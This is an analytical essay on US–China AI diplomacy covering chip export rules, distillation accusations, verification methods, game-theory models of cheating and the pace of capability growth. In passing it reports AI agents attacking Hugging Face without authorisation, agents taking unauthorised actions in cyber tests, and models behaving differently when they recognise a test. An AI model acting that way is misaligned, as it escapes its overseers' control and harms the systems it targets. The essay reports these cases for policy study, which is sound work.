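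Both of China's outright suspensions concerned Taiwan. China has mostly retaliated against chip controls through trade, where it has strong leverage. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped force Washington to back down in last year's trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). As long as Beijing can respond to a chip rule by restricting mineral exports, it has little reason to suspend talks about AI accidents. This protection for the talks could weaken as the United States and its allies find other suppliers.

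### The chip rule before Shenzhen

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 severely tested the separation between open competition and the agreed areas, because it targeted the companies training China's best models. These companies could not buy the most advanced chips but could rent them in data centres abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

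Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. The rule also applies when a data centre trains a model that somebody then supplies to a Chinese company, so the company cannot avoid the rule just by having a foreign intermediary do the training.

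Separately, exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department cites the risk that the chips will end up in China. The exception may also help American cloud companies win business in the five countries.

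The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue, and Bessent sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. Bessent could therefore have offered to soften the rule in return for something on AI safety, but there is no public sign that he did.

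China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Yet NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI. The account did not mention chips. On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban by two months, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

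Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described this as compartmentalising the chip dispute. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), he added that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure goes further. This resembles Rudd's framework, except that Rudd would have the two governments agree on the separation, while here Beijing can end it whenever it likes.

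Xi also had reasons to be patient that had little to do with AI. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, he wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Chinese officials see Trump as a check on harder-line Americans. The rule had also done little damage so far. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and Beijing does not know how strictly Washington will enforce it.

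The AI dialogue may have suffered, though the summit did not. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see officials in Washington fighting one another and did not know whom it could talk to. Neither government has blamed the chip rule for its silence about the November round.

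Linkage may also have held Washington back. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Lutnick was protecting the wider relationship, of which the trade truce is the largest part. There is no evidence that he had the AI talks in mind, but the delay would still mean that American competition was less open than Rudd's framework allows.

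### Distillation and access to models

Rudd's second and third tasks depend on negotiators being able to tell commercial rivalry from a shared danger. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is both. Companies legitimately distill their own models, which saves much of the cost of developing an ability from scratch. A company that distills a competitor's model without permission gets the benefit of the competitor's research for little more than the price of the answers.

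In September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. At about the same time, Anthropic reported more than 151 million requests from Alibaba to Claude between May and July 2026, with over 3,500 fake accounts in use at the peak, according to Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026).

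Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reported that China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its figures need outside confirmation. The security agencies' advisory treats a threat to American technological leadership as a security problem in itself, which makes it hard to separate the security complaint from the commercial one.

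Training a model on another's answers also creates a narrower security problem, because the new model can learn how to find flaws in software without learning when to refuse. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training, Chinese users are at risk too. Xakep reports that the forwarded material included internal code from a Chinese state company and working login details for a Russian government database. Beijing would presumably not want a state company's secrets on an American company's servers, so it has its own reason to stop the forwarding.

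Measures against distillation can also hinder safety testing. A tester probing a model's safeguards sends thousands of odd questions, and companies watch for the same pattern to detect distillation. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected offenders. A Chinese researcher who reached Claude through an intermediary to test it might therefore get altered answers and misjudge how safe it is. If the two governments want to compare testing methods, they will need a way to identify approved testers, and American companies will have to trust that those testers are not collecting training data.

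The accusations did not stop the September agreement on an incident channel. On 18 September, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain its models. Trump and Xi approved the channel a week later.

The dispute over access is about who may use the models. Leading American companies bar users in China, and the security agencies say Chinese developers get round this through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Washington sees the restrictions as a way to keep dangerous abilities from a rival and protect a commercial lead. Beijing sees them as denying Chinese banks and hospitals the tools that American ones can use to find and repair software flaws.

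Beijing has also considered restrictions. Its commerce ministry spent a month last summer talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). From 10 July, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) concludes that China, like the United States, now treats the most advanced AI as a national asset that needs controls. A source at a leading laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers fear Washington will ban their open models.

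Safety specialists have been reluctant to ask China to stop its companies from publishing their best new models. If Beijing did so, criminals abroad would lose easy access to those models, but American officials could no longer download and test them. Each government would then have to rely on the other's word about its most capable systems. A measure that either side took for commercial reasons could change what an AI safety agreement needs to contain.

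### The case for relying on a lead

Those who would rather keep a lead than negotiate rules point out that an agreement protects the United States only as long as Beijing honours it, while a lead does not depend on Beijing's consent. The country with the better model can find and repair flaws in its own software before a rival's model exploits them, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos. A company that is well ahead can also hold back a dangerous model for more tests without losing its place. Washington can detect chips crossing a border much more easily than it can check how a Chinese company trains its models.

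Amodei went further in a late 2024 essay, which The Cairo Review quotes. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, build its AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would do better to accept this offer than to keep competing. Under this plan, agreement would come at the end of the competition, largely on the coalition's terms.

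The November rule may show how long controls can delay Chinese developers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model that month, but the new restrictions could push it into 2027, according to an unnamed source cited by VOA. Another unnamed source said that Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would hurt developers sooner, because they use other models' answers to refine a model between major releases. Limits on computing power affect the long initial training that a new flagship needs.

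Still, a lead does not reduce some of the shared dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the leading companies, and a bigger American lead would not have stopped them. Criminals would also still have the open Chinese models they have already downloaded. The extra time a lead provides improves safety only if companies spend it on testing and repairs, and the Trump administration has not promised that they will.

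### The case that controls destroy cooperation

Triolo argues that the pursuit of a lead in AI makes an agreement impossible. He says that supporters of controlling AI through chips first wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, then narrowed their focus to China around 2021 and 2022. American officials then justified the controls by citing military uses. But Triolo says that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that no military-linked company would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad. Beijing therefore has reason to see the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy. Triolo also argues that nobody can establish safety rules that the whole world will accept without China.

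Triolo also thinks the controls make war more likely. If both governments believe that the first country to build AI with human-level general ability will gain a decisive advantage, each may consider attacking the other's data centres before that happens. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, whose factories make the chips American companies depend on. Neither government would know exactly how close the other was to building such AI, so a mistaken belief could be enough to prompt an attack. Triolo's remedies include direct talks about these systems and, to build confidence, looser controls on chips for running finished models.

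Triolo's prediction about diplomacy has fared badly so far. He wrote that American policy had blocked progress towards international safety rules and would continue to do so, but Trump and Xi have since agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel while Washington tightened its controls. Triolo now discusses how that channel could work. His argument about motive has held up better, since the November rule hit commercial developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. He told VOA that these companies rely more heavily on data centres abroad than their Chinese competitors do.

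Controls may also become less effective as China's industry improves. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs near the level of leading Western developers. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If Triolo's doubts about the controls prove right, Washington will have lost its leverage and given Chinese companies a reason never to depend on American chips again.

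### Sullivan's reply

Sullivan argued that the United States could keep its lead while holding a dialogue. Both governments want to avoid an accidental nuclear launch or an AI system that nobody can stop, whatever happens in the chip market, so Washington should not have to make concessions on chips in exchange for such talks. Biden and Xi made the Lima statement two years after the first major chip controls. Washington widened the controls again a few weeks later, and neither leader withdrew the statement.

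The record supports Sullivan's position for agreements that demand little of either side. The two governments have produced a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a channel to which neither has publicly assigned staff, and an unpublished understanding about military decisions. None of these slows down AI developers. Under the kind of agreement McGuire wants, Beijing would have to accept some limits on Chinese AI development at the request of a government that is also cutting off its computing power. Triolo's objection is much stronger for that kind of agreement, though no case has tested it.

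Beijing suspended the climate talks in 2022 and the arms-control talks in 2024 over Taiwan, so looser chip controls would not have saved either. To keep the incident channel from being suspended too, the two governments would have to agree in advance that it stays open during a Taiwan crisis, when both would need it most. A dispute over chips could come sooner than that, because the trade truce expires on 10 January, the minerals suspension on 27 January, and the grace period for overseas data centres on 17 February. If Beijing retaliates, it will have to choose between restricting minerals again and walking away from the AI talks.

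## Verification and incentives between rivals that do not trust each other

Rudd did not expect goodwill to get the two governments through disputes like those due in January and February. In *The Avoidable War*, he wrote of the "death of mutual trust" between them, as Axios reported when the book came out. His framework drops the trust from "trust, but verify", Ronald Reagan's maxim for dealing with the Soviet Union, and would rely only on the verification systems that each country already operates.

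Such systems are national means of verification, which a state can use without the other's help: satellites, intercepted communications, seismographs and spies. Washington and Moscow checked compliance with their agreements of the early 1970s this way, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Each side still needed the other not to interfere with its means of checking. Both promised this in the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and later treaties on missiles and nuclear tests repeated the promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows that wording for a draft AI treaty. Rudd's rule would need a similar clause, prohibiting, for example, hiding data centres from satellites or falsifying chip shipping records.

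### What outsiders can see

National means of verification work best on large buildings. A big AI data centre can use as much power as a small city, and nearly all of it turns into heat. The chillers that remove this heat are hard to hide, as *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, an American research group, explains. Epoch AI compares satellite pictures with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity within fairly narrow margins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite pictures as a useful independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

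Most of this public work has covered American sites, where permits and local news help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated on 23 November 2026, also lists a report on Huawei's Horinger data centre in China. Beijing can read American permits and company filings, while Washington probably learns much less from Chinese paperwork and so has to depend more on satellites and spies.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its searches may miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, which together could have significant computing power. A site just below that size can run tens of thousands of advanced chips. Epoch AI also warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

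Chip sales provide a second source. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a loose upper bound on the size of the largest secret cluster. According to the paper, a state would find it difficult to hide a site with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but nobody can rule one out with full confidence.

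Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets several sites work on one model. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each hold as many as one site with 100,000, and each is much harder to spot. Tracking is easier while a few companies make nearly all the chips. As Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, Washington will learn less from American sales records, so the export controls may eventually reduce what it knows about China's computing power.

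Released models are the other visible part. This helps Washington more than Beijing because most Chinese developers publish their models, but the published version may differ from the one the developer uses internally. Beijing learns about closed American models mainly from companies and outside testers. On 4 August, for instance, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled cyber tests.

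### Inside laboratories and headquarters

Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model, answering customers' questions or using an unreleased system for the company's own research. Model weights are even harder to track because they are files that can be copied. A developer can show an inspector that it has deleted one copy, but it cannot easily prove that no others exist.

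Individual AI agents are also hard to track from outside. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that an agent on a home computer leaves the same traces as a person using it. Another interviewee, a security engineer, recalled years of trying to flag odd server or browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". But the software engineer added that models small enough for home computers reason poorly, so for now the more dangerous systems mostly need hardware that is easier to find.

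Spies and whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. The draft superintelligence treaty cites American precedents, including a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Washington could make a similar offer to Chinese engineers who report a hidden data centre, but Beijing would see it as poaching and espionage. An agency that breaks into a laboratory's network to check on a model can also copy its weights, so the company cannot tell whether the intrusion is verification or theft.

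*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite pictures and public information are only supplements. The paper describes only national intelligence as a layer that a state may be able to operate alone, and it rates its effectiveness as "unclear".

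In a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues are optimistic about six layers of verification used together, having found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them, and most of those layers require equipment in the other country's data centres. Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that verification will need some participation from the monitored country and that most methods need years of research. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

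Rudd's rule therefore combines two conditions, trust and cooperation, that can exist separately. An inspector with a sealed sensor does not have to trust the host, but the host has to let the inspector in. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University (2026) argues for this kind of arrangement. She writes that Cold War arms control went ahead without trust, and that AI developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing the model's weights or data. She wants rivals to design these checks jointly, which asks more of them than Rudd does. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told The Straits Times in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the AI talks would become substantive only after the two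 sides had built trust.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun designing verification methods together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues turn general safety goals into specific claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

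Both governments also have limited knowledge of their own companies, so either could break a promise without knowing it. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that the voluntary accord American companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for telling regulators about safety problems. The main federal testing centre has $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Beijing has more power over companies, but it has divided oversight among several agencies, and many of its best specialists work at institutes that cannot demand access to a model.

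### How far each commitment can be checked

| Commitment | What a rival can see alone | What a fuller check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Whether the methods work, by trying them | Nothing more |
| Warning of an accident | Damage to its own networks | The developer's logs |
| Testing models before release | How published models behave | A secure way to test closed models |
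| Limiting very large training runs | Big data centres and many chip sales | Inspectors, chip records or sensors on site |
| No attacks on nuclear command | Some intrusions, but often not who made them | Shared forensic evidence |
| No systems that copy themselves | Little until one escapes | Access to unreleased models |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Almost nothing | Military records that neither side is likely to share |
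| Human control of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Details of nuclear command that neither side is likely to share |

A limit on training runs is the easiest to verify of the commitments that would heavily burden a developer, but it is missing from the official agenda. Baker and colleagues note that even perfect verification of such a limit would not prove a model safe, since it would show only that the company trained the model with fewer than a certain number of operations. Testing the model itself is more direct, but Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages. To protect secrets, they propose running the test inside a protected area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's data and both can confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But they doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state.

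### Why a government might keep its word

Detecting cheating matters only if the cheater loses something by being caught. Baker and colleagues note that a state that holds back alone may fall behind a rival that does not, which tempts each state to cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that every few months each government chooses whether to keep an agreed limit or secretly break it. A government that cheats while the other complies receives a payoff T. Each receives R if both comply and P if both have abandoned the limit, where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. In a single round both governments would cheat, although both would be better off if both complied.

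Repetition changes the calculation, because a government that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to this one. The round after that has weight δ², and so on. Suppose the victim discovers the cheating after k rounds and never cooperates again.

For k rounds the cheat gains T − R per round over what honest conduct would have brought. In every later round it loses R − P. The weights on the first k rounds add up to (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), and the weights on all the later ones to δ^k/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if the weighted loss is at least as large as the weighted gain. The divisor 1 − δ appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

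δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the weight the cheat puts on the round in which its punishment starts. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is one half, so that round must count at least half as much as the current round. This means δ must be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one round, and at least about 0.71 (the square root of one half) if it takes two.

For a government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.6, permanent compliance is worth 7.5. Cheating is worth 6.5 if the rival detects it after one round and 8.9 if detection takes two. One extra round of delay therefore makes cheating more attractive than complying, even though the government's character and aims have not changed.

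δ measures more than patience. It also includes the chance that there will be a next round. A leader who sees a 30 percent risk in every round that a crisis over Taiwan will end the arrangement anyway cannot have a δ above 0.70, which is just too low when discovery takes two rounds. China's suspension of the climate and arms-control talks therefore has a cost beyond those talks, since it gives both capitals a reason to expect the next agreement to be short-lived.

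Detection can deter cheating even when it is uncertain. Suppose the victim has a fixed chance p of discovering the cheating in each round. With the same payoffs, complying is the better choice when δ is at least 1/(1 + p). A government with a δ of 0.9 would therefore comply if the chance of discovery were at least about one in nine per round. Satellites and chip records that miss many violations may still deter a patient government from building a large secret data centre. If the chance is only 2 percent, δ has to be at least about 0.98, and if it is zero, no government that discounts the future would comply for fear of being caught.

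### What the model omits

The model's payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured what either government would gain by cheating on an AI agreement. The payoffs also stay the same in every round, which is a poor assumption if AI is improving quickly. The model leaves out what the honest side loses while the other cheats. That loss does not affect the cheat's calculation, but fear of it may keep a government from signing.

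The model also assumes that the victim never makes a mistake. If each round has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and every alarm ends cooperation for good, an agreement that nobody has broken will last ten rounds on average. Rudd's procedure, in which the two sides seek clarification before they escalate, would prevent some of these collapses. But a guilty government can use the time to keep cheating, so more forgiveness means a longer k.

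A threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe. The United States and China resumed climate talks within months of the 2022 suspension because both had reasons to. A government that expects forgiveness has less to lose by cheating, so it needs a higher δ than the formula gives to keep cooperating.

Each country in the model is a single player that controls everything done on its territory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from Washington, and a threat to end cooperation cannot deter a government from something it did not know about. The model also leaves out domestic opinion. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. An administration that could win votes by slowing down would be less tempted to cheat on an agreement to do so.

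### Accident warnings and military limits

A government that stays silent about a runaway AI system avoids embarrassment and keeps a few secrets. That is a much smaller prize than a secret lead in weapons. Lower T from 5 to 3.5 and leave R and P alone, and the required δ falls sharply:

| Rounds until discovery (k) | Minimum δ when T = 5 | Minimum δ when T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
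| 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

A government facing the smaller temptation could comply even if its silence would go unnoticed for four rounds, and it would need slightly less patience than one facing the stronger temptation whose silence would go unnoticed for two. If a government gains no more from silence than from warning (T is no larger than R), it has no reason to cheat, however long discovery takes. This is close to the position of MacCarthy and Schonander, in which each government adopts parallel measures for its own benefit.

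The receiver of a warning can also check much of it independently. If Washington sends Beijing the addresses from which a runaway system is operating, Chinese engineers can look for them in their own logs and block them. They can take these urgent steps without believing the American account of how the accident happened. Proving that it was an accident takes much more evidence, as the Hugging Face case showed. The remaining danger is that a government could deliberately report an attack as an accident. Even one such lie, if exposed, would make every later warning less useful.

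Limits on military use have the opposite problems. A commander who lets software pick targets faster than the enemy can react may win a battle, so T is large. A violation may never be detected, because a missile looks the same in flight whether a machine or an officer fired it. Udinmwen notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. Counting chips would not help much, because the methods that Baker and colleagues study apply to the use of thousands of chips over months, and a military can run a finished targeting model on far fewer.

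The threatened punishment is also weakest here, because any evidence of a violation will most likely appear during a war, when cooperation has already broken down and the victim has little left to withdraw. Armies may still keep people in charge because they fear their own software's mistakes, and that motive doesn't depend on inspections. It protects the Lima promise on nuclear weapons much better than the Shenzhen one, since speed is a real advantage in conventional fighting.

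### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Much of the writing on AI verification borrows from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear arms control. The same differences between AI and nuclear weapons recur in these works: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies develop it, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

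The first difference weakens Rudd's rule the most. An analyst who counts missile silos in satellite images knows something about their purpose, but can't tell from the same kind of image whether a data centre is screening X-rays or planning air strikes. A study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, cited by Hatz, concludes that AI verification will require engineers to make permitted systems easier to distinguish from forbidden ones. Nobody yet knows how to do that for a general-purpose model.

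Dong adds that developers constantly update models and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Inspectors do not face these problems with a missile on a launcher. She concludes that a one-time certificate would give little assurance and that checks must be continuous, which makes them more intrusive than photographing missile silos from orbit.

In comparisons between AI and nuclear verification, computer chips are usually the counterpart of uranium, because both are physical and only a few suppliers can produce them in usable form. The analogy holds for training new models but is weaker afterwards, because chips emit no detectable radiation and a published model can be copied to thousands of computers without a physical shipment. In a 2023 study covered by Hatz, Mauricio Baker argued that negotiators could still reduce the difficulties to the level nuclear inspectors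 handled if they focused on chips and prepared the verification technology early.

The history of biological arms control may be a better guide to the politics of verifying AI agreements. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets and at least as much influence in Washington. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics also expect Beijing to be deceptive, based on its record in arms control and military communication.

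Nuclear negotiators dealt with weak verification partly by capping only what they could observe. The first US–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. It did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands over the following decade. An AI agreement that capped only large data centres would be similarly easy to verify, but it would leave developers free to build more capable systems with the same chips.

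## What fast changes in AI capability do to the framework

AI capability can change so fast that a rule loses its value between two summits, whereas the 1972 limit on missile launchers took a decade to lose much of its value. Fast progress also makes cheating more tempting, because a secret lead is worth more when it grows quickly. But fast progress can help diplomacy too. In the spring of 2026, one American model seems to have led the Trump administration to reopen talks it had ignored for more than a year.

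### Rules that go out of date

The usual measure of pace is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure was devised by METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate.

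The Lima statement and the Shenzhen summit were 24 months apart. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown 64-fold (2⁶) in that time. A model that could do half an hour's work when Biden met Xi in Lima would have had a successor that could do 32 hours' work when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Nobody can check that figure properly. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and 32 hours is twice that. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the doubling rate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks doubled every eight months, which gives an eightfold increase between the summits. METR's January 2026 estimate of a doubling every 89 days since 2024 gives about a 300-fold increase. Even an eightfold increase is a big change for a rule that nobody revised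 in the meantime.

The nuclear half of the Lima statement still applies as AI changes because it concerns the decision to launch, and the nature of that decision doesn't depend on the software that produced the advice. The two presidents also stressed, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, that military AI should develop in a "prudent and responsible manner". That wording is too vague for changes in AI to make it outdated.

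Rules tied to a specific capability go out of date fastest. Suppose negotiators in 2024 had defined a dangerous model as one that could answer graduate-level science questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a well-known set of such questions and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The rule would have treated the two models alike, even though GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

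A test that measures the danger more directly can also become outdated within months. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that a model must break into in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The American models were closed, but Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights. Until then, a ban on releasing any model that could finish the exercise would have affected a few American companies, and after that it would have come too late. The network has no active defenders, so finishing the exercise does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

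### A larger prize

If AI improves faster, a secret programme gets further before anyone notices it, so T, the cheat's payoff in the repeated game, goes up. Raise it from 5 to 9, leave the payoffs for mutual compliance (R = 3) and for collapse (P = 1) alone, and the required weight on the future (δ) rises as follows:

| Rounds until discovery (k) | Minimum δ when T = 5 | Minimum δ when T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
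| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

A leader whose fear of a Taiwan crisis keeps his δ at 0.70 might still comply when the prize is the smaller one, if the other side would catch him cheating within one round. He cheats for the larger prize even if he would be caught that quickly.

The formula also assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat. If a few months of secret work produced a permanent lead, the cheat would lose nothing when cooperation ended. Its payoff after discovery would be R or better instead of P, and no δ below 1 would make compliance worthwhile. Better satellites would help only if they detected the programme before the lead became permanent.

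### Promises from a state that is growing stronger

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war is costly and some bargain would usually leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is a commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise restraint, because nothing would stop it from demanding more once it is strong. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large and rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure.

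A hypothetical example shows why speed matters. Two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning everything for both years and suffers losses of 20, so fighting is worth 120 to it. If it waits a year, it would have only a 10 percent chance of winning the second year's 100 and would suffer losses of 10, so fighting would then be worth nothing. The rising state can offer the whole of the first year's 100 to keep the peace, but it has no reason to offer anything in the second year. The declining state therefore fights, because it expects 120 from fighting now and at most 100 from peace.

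Yet the rising state can expect only 40 from that war. Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 125 over the two years and the rising state 75. The deal fails because 25 of the 125 would have to come in the second year, when the declining state could no longer force the rising state to hand it over. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, it could expect 40 from fighting in the second year. The rising state would then have to keep offering at least that much, so a peaceful deal worth up to 140 to the declining state would become possible.

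The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement, although a declining state would be more likely to refuse to sign, break the limits or sabotage a laboratory than to start a war. Beijing has to consider whether the United States would keep a promise to share safety techniques, or to leave Chinese companies alone, after American laboratories had automated their research. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that China sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The newspaper also describes the reverse worry in Washington, that Beijing pleads weakness, wins concessions and keeps them after it has caught up. The usual example is China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

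Nuclear weapons limit how far the balance can shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from an AI far smarter than people. If he is right, the declining state can still hurt the rising one, much as in the example where its chances fell only to 50 percent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

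### How large the gap is

The two governments may disagree about which of them is rising. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability cannot be counted the way missiles can, and that the tests for it are imprecise, so each side might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

Most estimates of the US–China gap are in months. The evaluator finds the older American model that a new Chinese one matches and counts the time between their releases. For its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored models like students taking an exam. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and assumed the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. Fitting all the results at once puts every model on one scale, even if the tests vary in difficulty.

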